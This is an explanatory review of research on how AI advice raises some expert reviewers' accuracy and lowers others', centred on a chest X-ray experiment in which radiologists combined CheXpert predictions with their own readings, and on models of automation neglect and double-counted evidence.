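# Why AI assistance helps some expert reviewers and harms others

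## How an AI assistant can raise one reviewer's accuracy and lower another's

In AI-assisted review, an AI system examines a case and offers an opinion, and a person then makes the final judgment. The case may be a chest X-ray, a tissue slide, a software change, a question about a future event or an answer written by another AI system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. Law and public expectation favour it because a human expert can be held responsible for a decision in a way that software cannot.

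Evidence is mixed on whether AI advice makes reviewers more accurate, as organisations that adopt it usually expect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists studies that found large gains, studies that found no improvement, including one with expert radiologists, and some in which performance got worse. Differences in study design explain part of this variation. But results can also differ within a study, with some reviewers becoming more accurate and others less accurate when they use the same AI on the same kind of case.

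### Terms

A reviewer is a person whose judgments about cases can be scored against correct answers. An overseer is a reviewer who judges the outputs or actions of an AI system. The assistance effect is a reviewer's accuracy with AI advice minus their accuracy without it, in percentage points.

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures both by recording the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the advice. A reviewer who drops a correct first answer for wrong advice has over-relied, and one who keeps a wrong first answer despite correct advice has under-relied. Many experiments record no first answer, which makes over-reliance harder to measure, because a reviewer who makes the same error as the AI might have made it alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and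 colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing people's accuracy with and without the AI's help on the cases it got wrong.

Automation bias is giving an automated system's advice more weight than it deserves relative to one's own evidence, and automation neglect is giving it too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats automation bias as one source of over-reliance, but reviewers can over-rely, in the sense of accepting wrong advice, without being biased. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer has only weak evidence against its advice, following it is sensible, but the reviewer will still accept some wrong advice.

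Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated reviewer who reports 80% confidence on a hundred cases gets about eighty of them right. Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill after a period of working with an aid. Researchers have studied whether this happens to doctors who perform colonoscopies. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is a stricter standard than a positive assistance effect.

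Medical studies often report accuracy as two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the reader clears. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the condition as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

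### Gains, losses and the break-even point

Suppose the AI is right on a share p of the cases. Advice will usually raise a reviewer's accuracy on those cases and lower it on the rest. Adding up the two changes in proportion to how often each kind of case occurs gives the reviewer's overall change:

assistance effect = p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any reviewer as long as the AI is equally accurate on the cases judged with and without its help. To illustrate a possible consequence, suppose two hypothetical reviewers both work with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

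| | Reviewer A, alone | Reviewer A, with AI | Reviewer B, alone | Reviewer B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right | 75% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Correct where the AI is wrong | 50% | 30% | 82% | 55% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 79.6% | 90% | 87% |

Reviewer A gains 17 points on the 80% of cases where the AI is right and loses 20 points on the 20% where it is wrong, for a net effect of 0.8 × 17 − 0.2 × 20 = +9.6 points. Reviewer B gains 3 points where the AI is right and loses 27 where it is wrong, for a net effect of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 27 = −3 points. Neither reaches complementarity, because A with the AI is slightly less accurate than the AI alone, and B is more accurate without the AI.

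The AI has no net effect on a reviewer's accuracy when its own accuracy equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This threshold is 20/37, or about 54%, for A and 27/30, or 90%, for B. An AI that is right 80% of the time therefore raises A's accuracy and lowers B's.

B appears to resist wrong advice slightly better than A but loses more to it, because B has more correct answers to lose. Berger and colleagues model advice-taking on the assumption that people do not change an answer when the AI agrees with them. The gain then depends on how many answers the reviewer would have got wrong alone and how often right advice corrects them. The loss depends on how many the reviewer would have got right alone and how often wrong advice overturns them. Under this assumption, wrong advice overturns 20 of A's 50 correct answers (40%) and 27 of B's 82 (33%). B also has little to gain,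 since following all the right advice would add only 8 points where the AI is right. To be as accurate with this AI as alone, at the same gain, B would have to limit the loss to 12 points, giving up about one correct answer in seven instead of one in three.

Real reviewers are often more stubborn than either. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos and other material, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. The pooled estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, for a net gain of roughly 3 points. In the five datasets where the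 same people judged with and without advice, both the best and worst thirds of performers gained on average. So B's pattern is possible, but being good at the task does not alone produce it.

A study of oversight tasks comes closer to the case where assistance does harm. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had paid raters judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI's answer was deceptive or its plan unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. In one condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from a Sonnet model that was right on 65.3% of the items. With this help, the group answer was 7.3 points more accurate where the model was right, but accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where it was wrong. Weighting these changes by how often the model was right or wrong gives 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points, which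 matches the overall move from 62.5% to 61.7%. In another condition, a Gemini model split the task into parts and answered most of them in advance. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% with this help, but still fell by more than 14 points where the model was wrong. The comparison between conditions is observational, so the help may not account for all of these differences.

The balance was more favourable in the legal review task studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Assisted reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

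The break-even figures assume that the gain and the loss stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes, but in practice they may well change too. A reviewer who hears that the AI has improved may check it less carefully, and each remaining error then does more damage. If B's loss grew from 27 to 45 points, the break-even accuracy would rise from 90% to about 94%. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be harder for a person to spot. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* derives a similar result from a formal model, in which a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, depending on how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how much the person trusts the AI.

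### What an average effect can hide

Experiments usually report the mean effect across all reviewers. In a group of five people like A and sixteen like B, the mean effect of assistance is zero, because five gains of 9.6 points cancel sixteen losses of 3. A report of "no effect" would be correct for the group even though the AI changed every member's accuracy. An employer who saw only the mean would not know that giving the AI to the five and withholding it from the sixteen could raise accuracy.

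*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows a similar cancellation in real brain-scan data. Overall specificity was 0.79 both with and without AI, but with AI it fell from 0.81 to 0.66 among inexperienced readers and rose from 0.70 to 0.79 among moderately experienced readers. Either change could be due to chance. The inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00, while the moderately experienced readers' sensitivity stayed at 0.97.

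Clearly positive averages can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents received most of that gain. The most experienced agents gained less, and the quality of their work occasionally declined.

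Finding out which reviewers benefit from AI advice is harder than measuring its average effect. An experiment that gives advice to one group and withholds it from another can estimate only the average, because nobody works under both conditions. Even when every reviewer works under both, individual estimates are noisy. If a reviewer is 80% accurate with or without advice, and judges 50 cases with it and 50 different cases without it, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A 3-point drop for one reviewer is therefore weak evidence of harm, and some of the variation in measured effects between reviewers will be due to chance.

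### Broad estimates across studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gave the first broad estimate of how people and AI perform together. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the resulting 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which makes different tasks comparable.

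Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Reviewer A fits this pattern, since the AI helps A a great deal but the pair is still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People sorting images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI's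 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Reviewer B, who is more accurate than the AI but loses accuracy by listening to it, would be an exception. The meta-analysis cannot show how common such exceptions are, because its effect sizes compare group averages.

The negative headline figure is also less certain than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Compared with the better of the human or the AI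 working alone, the two together tended to do worse without feedback (g = −0.17) and better with it (g = 0.12), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the link is only a correlation.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger synthesis from October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. They drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As in the earlier set, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. For reviewers like B, the relevant result is that combinations outperformed people alone by a wide margin where the AI was the stronger party, but not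 where the person was.

Evidence on experts using language models is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Two of the studies had comparable scores for diagnosis and management, and in these, clinicians with a model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher. The researchers would expect a new study's result to fall between a loss of about 32 points and a gain of about 41.

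## Chest X-rays: how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own reading

To see how radiologists weigh an AI's advice, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected each radiologist's estimates for the same chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They moved their estimates toward its predictions but did not become more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray.

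### The experiment

Each of 227 radiologists read part of a set of 324 past cases from Stanford's health system. Most of them worked for teleradiology companies, which interpret images remotely for hospitals. For each case, they used a slider to report how likely each finding was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of fourteen findings. The main analysis covers two broad ones. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lung, which may come from fluid, pus or blood. Cardiomediastinal abnormality is a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest.

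Agarwal and colleagues separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists read some X-rays with neither, some with only the AI's predictions, some with only the history and some with both. The experiment used three designs because no single one could answer every question.

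| | Radiologists | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 cases, 15 in each condition, with no repeats | No radiologist reads the same case with and without AI |
| Design 2 | 33 | The same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
| Design 3 | 35 | The same 50 cases, first without AI and then with it | A second look might change the reading by itself |

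Memory does not seem to have been a problem in design 2, because radiologists moved toward an AI prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Some radiologists in designs 1 and 3 could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference to their results.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, read all 324 cases with the clinical history but without the AI. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which may be wrong about some patients.

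The participants' skill and effort appear typical of clinical practice. They disagreed with the panel on about 19% of findings, as did the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) released the data as Collab-CXR in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. The dataset covers 104 findings and includes each panel member's readings, the time spent on each case and a log of the radiologists' clicks. The participants averaged 22 years of experience, and close to 60% had used AI tools before.

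### Effects on accuracy

The AI's AUROC on the two main findings was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions cut the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists described the AI as inaccurate.

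Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, counting a finding as 1 if present and 0 if absent. An estimate of 30% for an absent finding is off by 0.30. With the X-ray alone, the average distance was 0.226. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so they had no detectable effect on average. The clinical history reduced the distance by 0.009, or 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

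This average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, its predictions brought the radiologists closer to the panel. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, they moved further from the panel, and more of their follow-up decisions were wrong. Radiologists who were unsure about a finding without the AI became more accurate when they saw its prediction, while those who had put the probability below 20% became less accurate. A radiologist who is rightly confident that a lung is clear has little to gain from a prediction of 40%, but may move toward it anyway. The panel judged only about 15% of findings to be present, so the AI gave few predictions above 80%, and the results for those predictions are imprecise.

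Average distance is an imperfect measure because an extreme estimate can score better than the correct probability. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of a group of similar cases. A radiologist who answers 0% for all of them has an average distance of 0.10, while one who correctly answers 10% has an average distance of 0.18. A radiologist could therefore score worse after rightly becoming less sure. This probably does not explain the harm, however, because the share of wrong follow-up decisions also rose when the AI was uncertain, and a simulated radiologist who used the AI's predictions correctly scored much better with them on the same measure.

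The AI's predictions changed radiologists' recommendations as well as their stated probabilities. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel analysed about 40,000 treatment and follow-up decisions in Collab-CXR. Compared with clinical history alone, the AI's predictions lowered radiologists' odds of recommending treatment or follow-up when the AI's confidence was below its median, and raised them when it was above.

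Effects also differed between radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of radiologists improved on average with the AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve.

The AI's measured performance depends on the reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average unaided reading of the other participants in place of the Mount Sinai panel. The AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists by this standard, or 48% if the unaided readings came from the X-ray alone, without clinical history. Its predictions also did some harm on average, adding 0.008 or 0.019 to the distance. This standard may favour the radiologists, because they score better if they share their colleagues' habits, including any common mistakes. The panel had more specialised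 training but only five members. Agarwal and colleagues report that the pattern of gains and losses across cases was similar under both standards, which makes that finding more secure than the claim that the AI was better than most of the radiologists.

### A model of how radiologists update

A radiologist with perfect judgment could not be less accurate on average after seeing an AI's prediction, because they could always ignore it. To find out what the real radiologists did wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with this ideal, using a model from the economist David Grether.

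The model expresses probabilities as log-odds. The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39, and 80% has +1.39. On this scale, an ideal reader combines pieces of evidence by adding them.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its log-likelihood ratio. For an AI prediction of 40%, this is the logarithm of how often the AI gives 40% when the finding is present, divided by how often it gives 40% when the finding is absent. A positive value is evidence for the finding, and a negative value is evidence against it. The model describes a radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI as:

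log-odds with AI = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + d × (own log-odds)

The radiologist gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to their own. An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger.

Radiologists can also get the log-likelihood ratio itself wrong. An ideal reader judges how informative the AI's prediction is given what they have already seen in the image. If the prediction is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds little. Signal dependence neglect means ignoring this overlap and treating the prediction as independent evidence.

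To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used 11,420 pairs of estimates from designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist judged the same finding with and without the AI. To estimate what an ideal reader would have concluded from both sources, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided estimates. They then fitted three versions of the updating model, one assuming that radiologists ignored the overlap and two assuming that they allowed for it in different ways.

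The version with signal dependence neglect fitted far better than the others, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 against 32.2 and 29.3. It estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.01. The estimate of b means that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that would have been appropriate if it had been independent.

### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

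A radiologist might understand the overlap perfectly and give their own reading full weight (d = 1), but give the AI's evidence too little (b below 1). They would then adjust their estimate in the right direction on the log-odds scale, but not far enough.

Such a radiologist can miss out on improvements, but seeing the AI's prediction cannot make their decisions worse on average. Suppose they recommend follow-up whenever their probability estimate is above some threshold. If moving part of the way toward the ideal reader's estimate takes them across the threshold, moving all the way would too, so the ideal reader would also have changed every decision they change. Some of those changes will be wrong for individual patients because the evidence is uncertain, but on average they will do more good than harm when false alarms and missed findings are weighted by how harmful each is.

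A radiologist with automation bias (b above 1) moves too far in response to the AI's prediction, and can cross the decision threshold when the evidence does not justify it.

The proof for automation neglect requires d to be exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues focus their theoretical analysis on that case because the fitted value, 0.88, is close to 1, but the standard error of 0.01 means that the difference is unlikely to be chance. A value below 1 pulls every estimate toward 50%, which can cause errors. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. Anyone who weighs the errors this way should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one in three. Suppose a radiologist puts a finding at 32% and then sees an AI prediction that contains no new information. With d = 0.88, the estimate rises to 34%, and the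 radiologist switches to recommending follow-up without having learned anything new. A prediction with no new information can change the decision only if the estimate is already near the threshold.

Signal dependence neglect is more serious because it can move a radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive values of b and d, it can make the AI's advice harmful for some combinations of readings and predictions.

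### A worked example

Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist estimates a 20% probability from one X-ray, and the AI gives 40%. If the AI's predictions are accurate on average, its 40%, double the base rate, looks like evidence for the finding. Ignoring any overlap with the radiologist's reading, the log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction is the log-odds of 40% minus the log-odds of 20%, or −0.41 − (−1.39) = +0.98.

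With the fitted weights, the radiologist's new log-odds are 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−1.39), or about −0.97, which is a probability of about 28%. Nearly three points of the eight-point rise come from d being below 1, and the rest come from the AI's prediction.

But the overlap can change what the prediction means. Suppose the radiologist sees a faint shadow but discounts it because of the patient's history. The AI doesn't have the history, and it usually gives about 50% to images with a shadow like this. A prediction of 40% is lower than usual, which suggests this shadow is less worrying than most. Given what the radiologist already knows, the prediction might be mild evidence against the finding, with a log-likelihood ratio of −0.3. The correct log-odds would then be −1.39 − 0.3 = −1.69, or a probability of about 16%.

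Changing one error at a time shows what each contributes:

| Radiologist | b | d | Log-likelihood ratio used | Estimate after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 16% |
| Automation neglect only | 0.26 | 1 | −0.3 | 19% |
| Signal dependence neglect only | 1 | 1 | +0.98 | 40% |
| Fitted weights, with both errors | 0.26 | 0.88 | +0.98 | 28% |

The radiologist whose only error is automation neglect ends up slightly closer to the right answer than the original 20%. Both radiologists who ignore the overlap end up further away, and the one who gives the AI full weight does worst because their estimate rises to the AI's figure.

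In a case like this, giving the AI little weight limits the error that comes from ignoring the overlap. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about shared evidence, would make their estimates worse here, though it would help in cases where the AI's prediction added new information. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* also concludes from its formal model that people who double-count shared evidence can be most accurate when they trust the AI less than fully.

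That work also found low weights outside medicine, in data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. They gave the AI's information 0.285 of the weight an ideal reader would have, close to the radiologists' 0.26. Even so, the help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Correcting the weight would have added about 2.6 points for people using the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing for those using the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b.

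*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of double-counting. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence are, and let T be their sum. Let λ be the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person gives the AI full weight but ignores the overlap, their expected error is:

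expected error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The second term is the extra error caused by the overlap, and it disappears when λ is 0. Without the AI, τ_A is 0 and the expected error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), so advice does harm on average only when τ_A is less than (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). This requires the overlap to be more than half and the AI to be fairly weak. If the person already knows 75% of the AI's evidence, the AI does harm on average only if it is less than half as informative as everything the person already knows. In this model, double-counting a strong AI's evidence reduces the benefit of its advice and may mislead people in particular cases, but it does not make them worse on average. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the benefit further.

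### How well the model fits

To test a prediction of signal dependence neglect, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the strength of the AI's evidence for each unaided reading in two ways, with and without allowing for the overlap, and used the results to sort the readings into three groups. They then compared the AI's actual effect in each group with the effect the models implied. Negative numbers in the table mean that the AI brought the estimates closer to the panel's verdict.

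| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in distance | Ideal reader | Model with both errors | Model with automation neglect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's evidence seems no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| AI's evidence seems stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| AI's evidence seems to point the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

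Weighted by group size, the actual changes average about +0.002, because large gains on a quarter of the readings roughly cancel smaller losses on the rest. Only the model with both errors predicts losses where they occurred. It gets the direction of the changes right but underestimates their size, especially in the group that gained, where the actual improvement was about five times what the model implied.

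On average, the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and this is where they gained most clearly. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists might be reluctant to rule anything out, perhaps for fear of being sued, and so might report whichever was higher, their own probability or the AI's. That rule can't explain the lower estimates, because it never lowers an estimate.

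The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. The main estimates assume that the radiologists' stated probabilities are well calibrated, which may not be true. When Agarwal and colleagues first adjusted the unaided estimates to match how often findings were present by the panel's standard, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. But the radiologists now seemed to discount the AI's evidence only slightly more than their own, so much of the apparent automation neglect may reflect how they use the probability scale. The model comparison was also not in the preregistered plan.

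Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, question the log-odds formula itself. They asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of which side of 21 was more likely and could revise their estimates. They barely changed a confident estimate when the AI agreed with it, and made their largest changes when the AI contradicted one. The log-odds formula instead predicts small changes near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle. Two other rules, in which people shift part of the way toward a belief that fits the AI's recommendation, predicted the participants' answers better.

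This is a reason not to read b and d as a literal description of how a radiologist thinks. But judging ages from photographs differed from reading X-rays in important ways, since the participants were not experts and the AI gave them a verdict without a probability. Agarwal and colleagues tried a more flexible formula on their own data and found that it put the line between recommending and not recommending follow-up in nearly the same place.

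### Routing cases to the AI, the radiologist or both

If radiologists often use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital might do better to show them the predictions for only some cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea with routing, in which a rule fixed in advance assigns each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. Researchers have also tried routing for human raters of AI outputs.

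The rule in this analysis depends only on the AI's prediction. For each level of prediction, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the cost of errors under each of the three arrangements, counting a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, in line with the radiologists' own recommendations. They then added $10 per patient for the radiologist's time, roughly what they had paid, and nothing for the AI. The best arrangement for each case is the one with the lowest total cost. The answer depends on the dollar cost assigned to a missed finding, so they repeated the calculation over a wide range of values.

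For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100, because the radiologist's time then costs more than the errors it would prevent. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take over more of the cases on which the AI is uncertain. Even when a miss is extremely costly, they should read only 51% of cases, most of them without the AI. Radiologists assisted by the AI would therefore handle at most about a quarter of all cases.

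When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its predictions make radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still and takes none of their time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them less accurate than they would be on their own.

Routing improves accuracy and saves time. Unaided radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their errors were as serious as about 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The most accurate routing rule led to fewer serious errors and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

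The results would change a great deal if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. There would be no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them, so every case would go either to the AI alone or to an assisted radiologist. If a missed finding costs $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's opinion would not change the decision, and assisted radiologists would decide the other 79%. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on errors in combining the evidence, which better training or tools might reduce.

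One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for this kind of separation in practice. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports on an editorial in which he and the physician-scientist Eric Topol called for AI and radiologists to have clearly defined roles, instead of trying to blend their work.

The routing figures are calculated from the experiment, and no radiologist has worked under the rule. Radiologists who knew they were receiving only the cases the AI was uncertain about might read them differently. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. If the AI is confident about airspace opacity but unsure about the heart, a radiologist still has to look at the image, and the hospital saves little time. The share of cases that goes to the AI also depends on the reference standard, and would probably be smaller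 if the standard were the participants' own readings, against which the AI performed less well.

### Limits of the experiment

CheXpert dates from 2019 and works from small images (320 by 320 pixels). It had no access to the clinical history, which was one of the radiologists' main advantages over it. A current system that could read the history might give better advice, but it would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologist. Radiologists could therefore double-count more evidence even as the AI improved.

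The AI gave the radiologists only a list of probabilities. They could not see which part of the image had led to a prediction of 40%, so they had no direct way to check whether the AI was reacting to something they had already considered. Marking the suspicious area might make this overlap easier to recognise, but the experiment did not test that.

Training was also brief. The radiologists read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, watched a video, and looked at fifty example X-rays with the AI's predictions. They had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting. Depending on the design, each then read 30 to 120 cases with the AI, which may be too few to learn when to trust it.

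Evidence from hospitals suggests that radiologists reject fewer of an AI's findings the longer they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged as positive, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because either would raise them.

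## Chest X-rays: can anyone predict which radiologists will gain?

About half of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment improved with the AI and half got worse. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that neither a radiologist's background nor their skill without the AI reliably predicted the effect. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists who were less accurate alone and, among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated. These associations are too weak to predict which individual radiologists will gain. It is also unclear how much of the variation between radiologists is due to chance.

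### Experience, specialty and familiarity with AI

Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists and fifteen findings. The AI gave a single prediction for fractures, so they used it for both rib and shoulder fractures. They again measured error as distance from the panel, but used the panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of its yes-or-no verdict. A radiologist's gain is their average error without the AI minus their average error with it, so a positive number means improvement.

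The average gain from AI assistance was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.29. Estimates for individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to +1.440. Radiologists differed much more in skill, with average unaided errors ranging from about 6 to 14 points. On the single question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, individual estimates ranged from −8.9 to +5.6.

The AI looks better on other measures. With its help, AUROC across all findings rose by 0.024. Estimated sensitivity rose for every radiologist, by 1.9 to 11.8 points, while the change in specificity ranged from −4.0 to +3.1 points. So a radiologist whose probabilities moved away from the panel's may still have caught more findings.

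A survey gave Yu and colleagues three possible predictors for 136 of the radiologists. They also combined all three in a model, fitted it on half of the radiologists and used it to predict gains in the other half. Yu and colleagues report these average gains:

| Groups compared | Gain in first group | Gain in second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six years of experience, or more | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
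| Not a thoracic specialist, or a specialist | +0.07 | +0.12 | 0.81 |
| No experience with AI tools, or some | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.47 |
| Low gain predicted by the model, or high | +0.09 | +0.07 | 0.92 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from chance, and the radiologists for whom the model predicted larger gains improved slightly less. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that experience matters. The p-value for experience implies a confidence interval from about −0.26 to +0.67 for the difference between the two groups. Yu and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into two halves that differed by 0.83 points.

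### Skill without the AI, and regression to the mean

Less accurate radiologists might gain more from AI assistance because they have more errors to correct. This is hard to test, because the obvious method produces that pattern even when it does not exist.

Suppose every radiologist has a true average error of 10 points, with or without the AI. Each reads one set of X-rays alone and another with the AI. On the unaided set, one radiologist has bad luck and an average error of 12, while another has good luck and an average error of 8. Luck on one set doesn't carry over to the other, so with the AI both average about 10. The first radiologist seems to have improved by 2 points and the second seems to have worsened by 2. A graph of gain against unaided error would then show the radiologists with the highest unaided error gaining most, even though all of them are equally skilled and the AI had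 no effect.

This is regression to the mean. It arises because the same unaided score appears twice in the calculation, once as the measure of skill and once as part of the gain. In a regression of gain on unaided error, the estimated slope is:

slope = (covariance of true gain and true error + noise variance) / (variance of true error + noise variance)

If true gain is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive. With a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the slope is 1/5, so each extra point of unaided error would appear to add 0.2 points of gain.

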